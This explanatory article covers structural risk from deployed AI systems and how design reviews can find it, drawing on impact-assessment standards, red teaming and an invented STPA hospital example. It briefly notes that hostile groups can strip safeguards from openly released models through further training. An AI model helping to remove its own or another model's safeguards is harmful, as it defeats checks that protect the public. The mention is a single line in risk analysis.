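# Reviewing deployed AI systems for structural risk: how the reviews work and who should conduct them

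## What structural risk and design review mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from interactions among AI systems, people, organisations and incentives, and that would remain after repairing one component or correcting one person's conduct. A design review is a structured examination of a system's purpose, architecture and operation that aims to change the design or the decision to deploy. Reviewers who look for structural risks must look beyond broken parts, because harm can occur while every part works.

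Freelancers on Freelancer.com, a large digital labour platform, apply for jobs with cover letters. Tailoring a letter used to take effort, which employers could treat as a sign of ability. Language models now let freelancers produce polished letters with little work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied these applications and found that as AI-assisted writing spread, cover letters lost value as a hiring signal and employers turned to other signals, such as an applicant's past work on the platform. Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated a market in which written applications no longer carry any information about ability. Compared with the market before language models, employers hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from an estimated model of the market and describe an extreme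 case, not observed hiring. Able freelancers can lose work in this way even when the writing tool does what its developer intended, applicants use it honestly and employers read carefully. One applicant giving up the tool would not make letters informative again.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term "structural risk" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when people use AI unethically and often maliciously, such as by faking a video to cause political disruption. An accident is when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, and so to remedies at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or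 punishment for culprits. Their structural perspective starts earlier in the chain, with the environment and incentives under which people make decisions about technology.

They separate the perspectives with a counterfactual. From the misuse and accident perspectives, changing one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, could greatly reduce the chance of harm. From the structural perspective, the level of risk would stay roughly the same after such a change. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They also cite the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one prominent reading, this helped cause and widen the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians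 still dispute how much the railways mattered.

AI can change the conditions under which people act, and those conditions can also change what people do with AI. For example, better tracking of missiles and submarines could make a state fear for its nuclear deterrent and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 shows the influence of conditions on how people use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, which had at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More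 or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

"Structural" can sound like an excuse. In the discussion below Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, remarked that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people who call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents do blame Boeing. Reviewers have good reason to resist that suggestion, because somebody usually decides the incentives inside a company. When reviewers find that a risk is structural, they should trace it to the people who can change those incentives.

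Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks by where the trouble starts:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing conditions that make AI more dangerous. Kilian's example is the norm of open-source publication. Developers who release a full model because their community expects it also hand it to hostile groups, who can strip out its safeguards with further training.
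- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology. Content-selection algorithms on social media may gradually shift users' preferences towards more extreme material and so polarise politics, an effect Kilian reports as widely believed.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles that make a risk grow. Companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead of rivals, states raise investment in AI for fear of other states, and the investment intensifies the commercial race.

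*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as a process in which a system's output becomes part of its input, amplifying or dampening the system's behaviour. Kilian's categories overlap. He also lists the premature release of an unsafe model under competitive pressure as an antecedent structural cause, and he concedes that classifying the interactions is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. The three headings are more useful for deciding where to look for risks than for classifying them. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, gives a reason to look early, because people worry about society's over-reliance on a powerful AI system but pay less attention to the chain of events that produces it.

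### A developer's reasons for leaving structural risk aside

Google DeepMind has recognised structural risk but set it aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It lists four areas of risk: misuse; misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; mistakes, where a system causes harm unknowingly; and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

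Shah and colleagues' plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They explain that structural risks are a much bigger category, that each one often needs its own approach, and that they are harder for a developer to address because they often call for new norms or institutions. Even deciding what counts as a solution may need wider political discussion. Shah and colleagues add that better alignment techniques would at least make solutions easier to carry out. Dafoe is one of the paper's authors, so unfamiliarity with structural risk can hardly explain its exclusion.

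These reasons concern who can fix a structural risk, but people may still be able to find one they can't fix. According to the same paper, examining a model can be enough to assess misalignment, but establishing safety against structural risks requires looking at the broader deployment context. This is a reason to review systems where people use them.

Shah and colleagues say that the cause of a structural harm lasts long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it, but this part of the definition fits such reviews poorly. In the flash crash of 2010, algorithmic trading agents fell into an unexpected feedback loop, and US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an afternoon. No single agent needed to be at fault, yet people had very little time to react. The other half of the definition, the counterfactual about changing one person or one system, is more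 useful to a reviewer.

### Two neighbouring meanings

"Systemic risk" is a term in European Union law, where the Digital Services Act and the AI Act attach duties to it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and finds that they stress the scale of harm and the collapse of functions that society depends on. Structural risk concerns how harm arises, whatever its scale. The cover-letter problem could arise on one small platform without being systemic. A defect in one model could do systemic damage if much of a country's infrastructure relied on that model, even if repairing it would end the harm. The terms are used loosely, though. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) applies "systemic" to indirect effects that nobody can trace to individual actions, which is close to what Zwetsloot and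 Dafoe call structural.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe took "structure" from social science, where it means the conditions people act within, in contrast to "agency", the choices of individuals. This meaning is unrelated to structural engineering.

### Whether the category is too broad to assess

The main objection to structural risk is that the category is too wide to assess, because almost any harm has incentives somewhere in its history. Kilian himself writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings and that the structural ones are hard to disentangle. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, and conclude that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. In a later reply below the post, Clarke called the abstraction mostly unnecessary and confusing. He argued that things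 go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that people thinking about AI risk should take account of all three. If he is right, a reviewer who reports that a system "carries structural risk" has not distinguished it from any other system.

Published lists of AI risks give the objection some support. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and classified 1,480 of them by cause. Some descriptions, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", were too broad to classify. In 21% of the coded risks, the cause was ambiguous or lay in an interaction between people and AI, and the frameworks rarely explained how such interactions work. Only 7% of the frameworks covered risks from several AI agents acting together. But these figures reflect how people write lists of risks, and a reviewer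 with access to one system and its users has more information than those lists contain.

Such a reviewer can ask about specific interactions instead of assessing the category. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) proposes mapping which actors take part, how decisions are spread across technical, organisational and institutional layers, where incentives conflict, and which feedback loops amplify or dampen harm. The map is meant to find points where a small intervention could have a large effect, not to predict every outcome. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a resource for people who audit AI systems, shows how to narrow a broad heading by separating an abstract risk from the mechanisms through which it becomes observable. For example, it lists four mechanisms for leakage of sensitive information. Auditors have tests for two of them, disclosure and memorisation, each with its own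 probes and severity scale. Leakage is an easy case because a tester can probe a model for it directly. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) tries to do something similar for organisations by tracing structural risks to a list of harms that could plausibly follow.

Hospitals have introduced AI that points out polyps to doctors during colonoscopies. A reviewer could ask whether doctors who work with the tool find less when it is off, a question precise enough that data could show either result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the tool entered routine use. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth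 that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, and seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a later Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on deskilling as scarce, so the cause remains unsettled.

The reply depends on that precision. It works for an interaction within one deployment if the reviewer can say what evidence would show that the interaction is absent. It is little help with the largest examples that Shah and colleagues give, such as humanity gradually losing control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, because no review of a single product could confirm or rule them out. A reviewer who asks about chosen interactions will also miss those that nobody thought of.

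### Design review, from security to AI

Design review is an established practice in information security. Engineers can in principle prove that a program behaves as expected on every input, but Galinkin (2022) points out in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* that the proof often takes more work than the software itself, and most software goes without one. Security teams rely instead on a series of steps during development that take less work. In a design review, they examine the architecture, design and operation of a system under development, and the resulting risks, while there is still time to build in controls such as authentication, encryption and logging. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Security Design Reviews* compares the process to an engineer checking an architect's plans for a building. At the chip maker Intel, a board with members from several disciplines reviews each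 product's architecture early in development, according to the company's *Security Architecture Review*.

Design review is closely related to two other security steps. Threat modelling predicts how attackers might get in, and penetration testing has testers try to break in. Practitioners disagree about whether threat modelling or design review should come first. Some model threats first so that the design review can concentrate on them. Galinkin puts the design review first, because a system that nobody has designed yet has too many possible threats for a list of them to be useful.

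Galinkin proposed applying design review to AI, ideally before deployment. The reviewers would ask how the team will notice when incoming data drift away from the training data, and whether it could use its logs to trace reported bad behaviour. They would also ask which inputs might cause problems, what other data the model should use, and which actions follow automatically from a prediction, and examine how the team collects, transforms and stores data. If the team decides against a safeguard, such as recalibrating the model, it should write down why.

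Most of these questions concern data and software. The one about automatic actions comes closest to addressing the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, but it does not cover what staff gain or lose by overruling a prediction, or how customers and competitors will adapt. Such questions have to be added in a structural assessment, the part of a design review that looks for structural risks. For the hiring platform, reviewers would ask what employers learn from a letter once every applicant has the tool, and what newcomers with no work history can show instead. There appears to be no published standard for this kind of design review, so anyone attempting one has to borrow from security, research on organisations, and safety engineering, which has long studied accidents in which no component fails.

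Model evaluations, impact assessments and audits are related to design reviews but serve different purposes. A model evaluation measures how a model performs on chosen tasks. Google DeepMind, for example, tests its models on tasks that stand in for dangerous capabilities. An impact assessment describes whom a system may affect and how, usually before an organisation commits to using it. An audit reports whether the evidence shows that a system or organisation meets stated criteria. A design review can draw on material from all three, but its reviewers have to turn that material into changes to the design, conditions on the system's use, or a decision not to deploy it.

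## When a review starts and what it covers

A design review starts when an event or date requires an organisation to examine a system. The reviewers decide what counts as part of the system and how closely to examine it, gather documents and ask questions. Organisations already take similar steps in impact assessments, and reviewers can use most of them to look for structural risk. But the usual procedures mostly assume that risk changes when somebody changes the system or its use, and structural risk can grow even when neither changes.

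### What starts a review

Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), a set of internal rules for its product teams, requires teams to update an impact assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), voluntary guidance on AI system impact assessment from two international standards bodies, has a broader list of triggers. Its final draft advises organisations to consider a new assessment when the system's users, data, performance or operating environment change. Other triggers include changes in customers' expectations, laws, contracts, affected groups, and the places and sectors where the organisation works. The assessment should come before the organisation makes the change. A summary by the law firm CMS of the version published in May 2025 gives much the same triggers.

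Adding a tool or permission should trigger a review even if the model itself hasn't changed. A model that drafts replies to customers becomes a different system once it can also issue refunds. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), risk in systems that act on a user's behalf increasingly depends on how developers combine models and tools, which permissions they grant, and how behaviour changes through use and memory. The company counted more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30% of them related to such agentic systems, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. These counts don't show how many reviews changed a design.

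The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 gives an open list of examples of change. The list doesn't include growth in users or incidents, but organisations should add both when reviewing for structural risk. On Freelancer.com, a developer that counted only its own users could have missed the decline of the cover letter, because applicants could get the same help from rival tools. The platform would need a review trigger that isn't tied to any one tool, such as a fall in how well cover letters predict whom employers hire.

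Some triggers for a review are known in advance. When a New Zealand government agency filled in Callaghan Innovation's *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for a public pilot on its website, it noted that later releases might have a standalone website and speak fluent Māori. Each of those plans could include a date for another review. Reviews on fixed dates also catch slow changes that no single event reveals, such as staff losing a skill. But *RAI Risk Assessment*, a guide from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, warns that organisations often assess the risks of AI only once.

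### Where the system ends

The scope of a review often determines its result. ISO/IEC 42005 lets organisations assess an entire AI system or one component that people use directly, and says that those with several interconnected systems should consider whether to assess them together. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) requires a review to cover the "configured system", which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, workflow, safeguards and operating context. R-BED is the work of one independent researcher, who states that it has not been validated empirically.

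In the guide to its assessment template, Microsoft (2022) works through an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds, and administrators use them to schedule nurses. A review that covers only the model mostly checks whether its predictions are accurate, so an accurate model passes. Reviewers find other problems when they also examine how staff use the predictions. The fictional team in the guide notes that a patient could lose a bed too early if the software allocates beds without anyone's approval, or if staff misread a prediction.

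A structural reviewer would also examine how the hospital's decisions are connected. The hospital bases two decisions on one prediction, so if the model underestimates how long patients will stay, the ward can run short of beds and nurses at the same time. Microsoft has teams assess stakeholders and harms separately for each intended use, so they can easily miss this connection. A later question about failures of the whole system gives them another chance to spot it.

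The hospital might also discharge patients according to the model's predictions and later retrain the model on those discharge dates. The hospital's records would then seem to confirm the predictions. According to the guide, patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays for financial reasons, so the model may predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. Retraining could entrench that pattern.

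Insurers are even further removed. The guide lists refusing claims on the basis of the predictions as an "unsupported use", which means Microsoft did not design or test for it, or advises customers to avoid it. Whether insurers can do it anyway depends partly on what the hospital's contracts let them see. Reviewers who examine only the software will not read those contracts, and will have little reason to speak to the families who look after patients sent home early.

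Reviewers can start with the decision that the system influences and ask who makes it, who supplies the tools for it, who bears the result, and who sets the incentives of everyone involved. STPA, a method from safety engineering, gives them a more systematic way to map who controls what. They will still have to leave some things out, for lack of time or access, but they should write down what they left out and why. Otherwise, if a report never mentions vendors, a manager may assume that the reviewers checked them and found no problem.

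### Structural questions

No standard list of structural questions appears to exist. The questions below are a working set that nobody has tested as a whole. Each one could have an answer that counts as evidence against the risk, and the last column lists places where reviewers could look for that evidence.

| Kind of risk | Questions | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence and exit | If the vendor withdrew the system or doubled its price, how long could the work continue? What would a replacement cost? | Contract terms; the last trial run without the system |
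| Shared failure | Who else relies on the same model, data or vendor, and would they all go wrong on the same cases? | Lists of suppliers; results from several systems on the same cases |
| Feedback into data or behaviour | Do the outputs shape the data that developers will later use to train or judge the system? How will people adapt to it? | Records of which outcomes followed a recommendation; behaviour before and after launch |
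| Shifted responsibility | Who answers for a wrong decision, and can that person realistically overrule the system? | Time allowed per case; how often staff overrule it, and what happens to them when they do |
| Loss of human skill | Which tasks will staff stop practising, and could they still do them unaided? | Staff performance with the system switched off |
| Concentration of control | Who can change the behaviour, price or availability of the system for everyone who relies on it? Who can object? | Update policies; market shares; rights of appeal |
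| Competitive pressure | What would the organisation lose by waiting, or by keeping a safeguard that its rivals lack? | Launch deadlines; staff targets; records of safeguards it rejected |

Dependence and concentration are distinct, though easy to confuse. A hospital that could replace its vendor within a week depends little on it, but the same vendor may still control what doctors see in a thousand other hospitals. If reviewers had asked about competitive pressure at Uber before the fatal crash of 2018, one specific answer could have been that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. Once a system is in use, reviewers can replace early estimates of dependence and shared failure with measurements.

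### What reviewers receive

Microsoft (2022) released its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template for other organisations to use, and it gives a good idea of what a reviewer receives. The product team describes the system's purpose, features, release dates, languages and links to other products, and can attach architecture diagrams and specifications. For each intended use, the team explains why the system will solve the problem, lists who could benefit or be harmed, and picks one of five descriptions of people's role, ranging from fixing faults after an alert to approving every output. Later pages cover predictable failures, misuse and data, and end with a table of harms and the team's first ideas for reducing them.

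Shifted responsibility gets the most attention of the seven structural risks. Teams must name the people who will oversee the system and describe their duties, but they don't have to show that those people will have the time or the incentive to step in. Someone who must approve hundreds of outputs an hour therefore meets the requirement just as well as someone who can spend a morning on each.

Teams using the template report whether the system's inputs may drift over time, and the guide gives the example of hospital practices that change until the predictions become less reliable. Neither document has a question about how the predictions might change hospital practice. The template also has no question about leaving a vendor, failure shared with other organisations, loss of skill, concentration of control or competitive pressure. A team can still enter such a risk, since the guide includes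 communities and society at large among the people a system may affect, but it has to think of the risk unprompted. Microsoft has since reworked the Standard that the template belonged to, so its teams may now work with different questions.

ISO/IEC 42005 treats incentives and competition as outside factors that can influence how an organisation runs its assessments. An organisation could consider both when planning an assessment and still never ask whether competition will push it to weaken a safeguard. The standard's headings cover unintended uses, the deployment environment, failures and foreseeable misuse, but none mentions vendor dependence, shared failure or loss of skill. According to CMS, the standard's annex of harms and benefits is organised around objectives such as fairness, reliability, privacy and environmental impact. One useful suggestion is to involve labour representatives,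 who may know better than the engineers whether staff can overrule the system in practice.

To answer the structural questions, reviewers will have to request documents that product teams don't normally submit. These include the vendor contract, staffing plans from before and after the launch, and the targets managers set for the people who use the system.

### Answers that depend on who gives them

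Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, examined how organisations assessed AI risk. They searched academic databases and Google in November 2022 and left out academic papers because they wanted frameworks in practical use. They selected 16 from governments, companies and other organisations, including Microsoft's template. Three offered general guidance, and the other 13 set out procedures that all used some form of questionnaire or checklist. The researchers concluded that the frameworks relied mainly on assessors' subjective answers, which their beliefs and experience could bias.

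Some of their other findings matter more for structural risk. Only three of the frameworks considered the people who buy AI systems, although buyers sign the contracts that make an organisation dependent on a vendor. Only two mentioned risks that safeguards create or fail to remove, both briefly. This is a serious gap because a safeguard can shift responsibility. For example, a rule that a person must approve every decision may just give the organisation someone to blame.

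The study is a survey of documents, and the researchers did not watch anyone use the frameworks, so they could not measure how much two assessors would disagree about the same system. Some of their classifications are also debatable. For example, they recorded Microsoft's template as not covering mitigation, although it has a column for teams' first ideas about mitigation.

Later sources raise similar concerns without measuring the bias. CSIRO lists subjective judgement as a drawback of these assessments and recommends concrete metrics, but CSIRO researchers also wrote the study, so the two sources aren't really independent. Microsoft reports that it now measures more capabilities and risks on a central testing platform. Reviewers should therefore rely less on opinion where a test exists, but a test before release can't show how a hospital's staff will behave a year later. For questions like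 that, two reviewers could at least answer separately and investigate any disagreements.

### Challenging the design

A red team is a group whose job is to challenge a plan or attack a system. It can question the plan itself, which a questionnaire about a planned system usually takes for granted. Most AI red teams today try to provoke harmful outputs from a finished model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that this practice loses much of red teaming's original purpose, and propose that red teams start work before anyone builds the system.

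In the first stage of the proposed review, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the project and why, and what neighbouring problems it might create. It may also imagine that the system works technically but fails socially or commercially. The people behind the project must say what they could never allow the system to do, which often brings out assumptions they had not noticed. Once there is a design, the red team looks for unexpected interactions between components and asks how users might game the system or rely on it too much, and whether the planned oversight would work in practice.

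Imagining technical success is especially useful for finding structural risk. A red team on the hiring platform could have assumed that the writing tool worked perfectly and every applicant used it, then asked what employers would do with the letters. That question leads almost directly to the loss of the hiring signal. Security reviewers who ask how the tool might break would have no particular reason to consider that loss. Majumdar and colleagues warn, though, that red teaming becomes mere performance if the organisation doesn't track the findings, act on them, and check that its fixes haven't caused new problems.

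### Matching depth to stakes

Few organisations could carry out a full structural review of every AI tool they use. ISO/IEC 42005 suggests using a short assessment to decide which systems need a full one, as long as the organisation documents what it counts as high-risk. Microsoft's template has three screening questions, which cover effects on a person's legal position or life opportunities, risk of physical or psychological injury, and threats to human rights. All three are about harm to individuals. For a coding assistant used by thousands of companies, the answer to each might be no, even though one recurring error could spread through all their products. A structural screen would also need questions about how many organisations could fail together and how hard it would be to return to earlier ways of working.

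The most careful recent discussion of how much assessment is justified concerns AI models rather than deployed systems. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply a principle of European Union law to the tests that the AI Act requires from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, but they write in a personal capacity. A proportionate evaluation has to pass three tests:

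- It is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to real differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden.
- It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its value.

Evaluators can begin with a cheap test and move to more demanding ones if the result is worrying or unclear. Mougan and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can find security flaws in software. The cheapest of their three tests, HonestCyberEval, gives the model direct access to the code that contains the flaw. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in realistic conditions, so testing can stop. Otherwise, evaluators move on to harder and more expensive tests.

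Structural reviews can follow the same order, but the quick first step is less reliable for them because a product team that reports no structural risk on a short form may not have thought of any. Reviewers should therefore let a system through only on positive evidence, such as staff having done the work without it last month, and should treat "don't know" as a reason to look further. They could read contracts and interview staff and the people affected, and then, where the stakes are high, switch the system off for a trial period.

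Srivastava sensibly adds that reviewers should classify a system by the harm it could do before they give it credit for any safeguards. Otherwise, credit for an untested safeguard could reduce the scrutiny that would have tested it.

He also shows how quickly the number of trials needed grows as the target failure rate falls. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It takes 29 failure-free trials to put the rate below one in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from normal operating conditions. Independence is a poor assumption for shared failures, because a hundred hospitals using one model may all make the same mistake on the same day.

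### What a review produces and when it expires

A team that uses Microsoft's template produces a table of harms, a list of the company rules that apply, and a list of the approvals it needs before development begins. In R-BED, the outcome is one of five decisions: deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision to a higher authority, fix a fault and test again, or stop. Permission to operate, with or without restrictions, includes a name, a date, an expiry date and the conditions that would cancel it. Because somebody has to act on a structural finding, reviewers should also describe the interaction and the evidence for it, name the person who can change it, and state the residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain after the change.

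They should also record harm separately from failure, and Srivastava's arithmetic shows why. For a given configured system, he treats the expected loss from failures as a product of three factors:

expected loss from failures = *p* × *q* × *s*

Here *p* is the probability of a failure, *q* is the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and *s* is the average severity of that harm. If a system never fails, *p* is zero and so is the result. Harm from behaviour that meets every requirement has its own line:

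expected loss from intended behaviour = *r* × *t*

Here *r* is the probability of such harm and *t* is its average severity. All the harm from a cover-letter tool that works perfectly belongs on the second line, so a review that counts only failures would miss it. Srivastava presents the first equation as an identity, not a tested way of forecasting losses. The equation applies only where reviewers can measure severity on a numerical scale.

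Most of the evidence behind a decision goes out of date. Srivastava proposes recording the exact configuration in which testers produced each piece of evidence, a date for reviewing it, sometimes a final expiry date, and the components it depends on. When somebody changes a component, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relied on that component. He offers these defaults as illustrations:

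| Reliance on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until testers repeat the test, although it can support the existing permission until a deadline. "Invalid" means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved again. In Srivastava's made-up example of an agent that handles refunds, a major model update invalidates one piece of evidence but doesn't affect evidence that is independent of the model, so the organisation can repeat only the affected tests. He admits that the scheme doesn't account for the combined effect of many small patches, and advises organisations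 to set their own limit.

The gap is larger for structural risk. The components Srivastava names, such as prompts, tools, permissions and workflow, all belong to the deployment. If competitors move to the same vendor or staff slowly get out of practice, none of these components changes, so the evidence still counts as valid until its review date. Reviewers could also list conditions outside the deployment as dependencies. Evidence that nurses can allocate beds by hand, for example, could expire a fixed number of months after they last did it.

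## Tracing hazards through the system of control

A list of structural questions helps only if one of them fits the interaction that causes trouble. Safety engineers search more methodically by mapping who directs each part of a system and what information comes back, then asking how each instruction on the map could lead to harm. One well-known method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is established practice in industries such as aviation and rail, but researchers have tried it on only a handful of AI systems.

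### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Engineers long analysed accidents as chains of events that began with a broken part or a human error. This approach became less useful as software spread, because software can work exactly as specified and still contribute to an accident. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed an accident model in which safety emerges from interactions between people, machines and organisations.

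Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs, and they argue that a good score is evidence about only one component. They draw a comparison with Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

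Their AI example is a model that helped American healthcare providers choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Testing the accuracy of the model's cost figures would not have exposed this, because the harm came from using accurate figures to decide who got help in an unequal health system.

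### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and John Thomas set out STPA in a 2018 handbook. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it for AI and provides a guideline with suggested sizes for each step.

Analysts start with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders agree they must avoid. A loss need not be physical. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), which uses STPA to assess a system that shortlists job applicants, gives loss of fairness as an example. Rismani and colleagues suggest four to six losses and never more than ten. For each loss, analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to the loss under bad enough conditions. They draw the system's boundary around what the people involved can influence. A roofing company, for example, can put a fence on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's. Analysts then restate each hazard as a design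 rule that forbids it. If the hazard is a worker near an unfenced edge, the rule is that nobody works near an unfenced edge.

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, a team, an organisation or a piece of software. Arrows pointing down the map show its instructions, called control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies Leveson's book of the same name to AI, lists four things every controller needs: a way to observe what is happening, an understanding of it, a way to decide, and the means to act. The understanding is often the weak point, because people can follow a sensible rule and still do harm if what they believe about the situation is out of date.

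An AI system can occupy different places on this map. If doctors may ignore its alarms, the alarms are feedback, but if hospital policy requires doctors to respond, the system directs them and belongs above them. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions for one medical system, and each version produced a different list of control actions to examine.

The third step is a search for unsafe control actions. Analysts take each action on the map and consider four ways in which it could produce a hazard:

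- The controller doesn't take the action when the situation calls for it.
- The controller takes the action, or a faulty version of it, in a situation where it creates a hazard.
- The controller takes the right action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller continues the action for too long or stops it too soon. This applies only to actions that last for some time.

A complete entry also gives the context, because the same action can be safe on one day and unsafe on another.

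Finally, analysts build loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take each unsafe action. For example, feedback may never arrive, the controller may misunderstand the situation, or nobody may carry out an instruction. Analysts turn the scenarios into requirements for the design, staff procedures or the organisation. They can do the whole analysis before a system exists or once it is in use, and they should repeat it when the control structure changes.

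### A constructed example: fewer rounds on the ward

The hospital, the software and all the figures in this example are invented.

Nurses on a ward measure each patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate every four hours and enter the readings in an electronic record. A model reads the record and sends an alert to a nurse's phone when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Hospital rules require the nurse to see that patient within 15 minutes. After six months the alerts seem reliable, so managers reduce routine rounds to one every eight hours.

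The reviewers and the hospital agree on two losses. One is a death or lasting injury that earlier treatment would have prevented (L1), and the other is nursing time spent on work that helps no patient (L2), which was the managers' reason for the change. The reviewers identify three hazards that can lead to L1:

- H1: a patient is deteriorating and nobody on the ward knows.
- H2: the ward has a warning about a patient, but nobody attends in time.
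- H3: the alerts have stopped and the ward has no other working way to find deteriorating patients.

The control structure has three controllers, with the highest authority at the top. The alert model is above the nurses because of the 15-minute rule.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Assumption behind its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the frequency of rounds and the number of nurses | Monthly report on the alerts | The alerts find nearly every deteriorating patient |
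| Alert model | Sends a nurse to a patient | Readings that nurses enter | The latest readings describe the patient's present condition |
| Nurses | Observe patients, measure vital signs, call a doctor | Readings, alerts, how patients look, what families report | A patient without an alert is probably stable |

The map shows that the model directs the nurses using readings that the nurses collect on their rounds, so when managers cut the rounds, they also cut the model's data. Someone who reviewed only the software would have no reason to look at the nurses' timetable.

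The reviewers then apply the four ways of being unsafe to each control action. These are six of their results:

| Control action | How it is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an alert | Not taken | The model sends no alert for a patient whose breathing is failing when the last reading is seven hours old | H1 |
| Reduce rounds | Taken | Managers reduce rounds on a ward where the model depends on readings from those rounds | H1 |
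| Send an alert | Taken | The model sends nurses to several stable patients while another patient urgently needs them | H2 |
| See the patient after an alert | Too late | A nurse reaches a deteriorating patient an hour after the alert | H2 |
| Keep the reduced schedule | Too long | Managers keep the eight-hour schedule after the ward begins to take sicker patients | H1 |
| Assign nurses to the ward | Stopped too soon | Managers move nurses elsewhere before anyone has shown that the ward can cope when the software is down | H3 |

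Even competent managers could reduce the rounds, because their monthly report omits patients whose condition nobody noticed until an emergency. The report gives the share of known deteriorations that the alerts found first, and it counts a deterioration as known only if an alert or a nurse on a round discovered it. The other patients go into a separate log that the managers don't see.

| Of every 100 patients who deteriorate | Rounds every 4 hours | Rounds every 8 hours |
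|---|---|---|
| An alert finds the problem first | 80 | 70 |
| A nurse finds it on a round | 15 | 5 |
| Nobody finds it until an emergency | 5 | 25 |
| Alerts' share in the monthly report | 80 of 95 (84%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |

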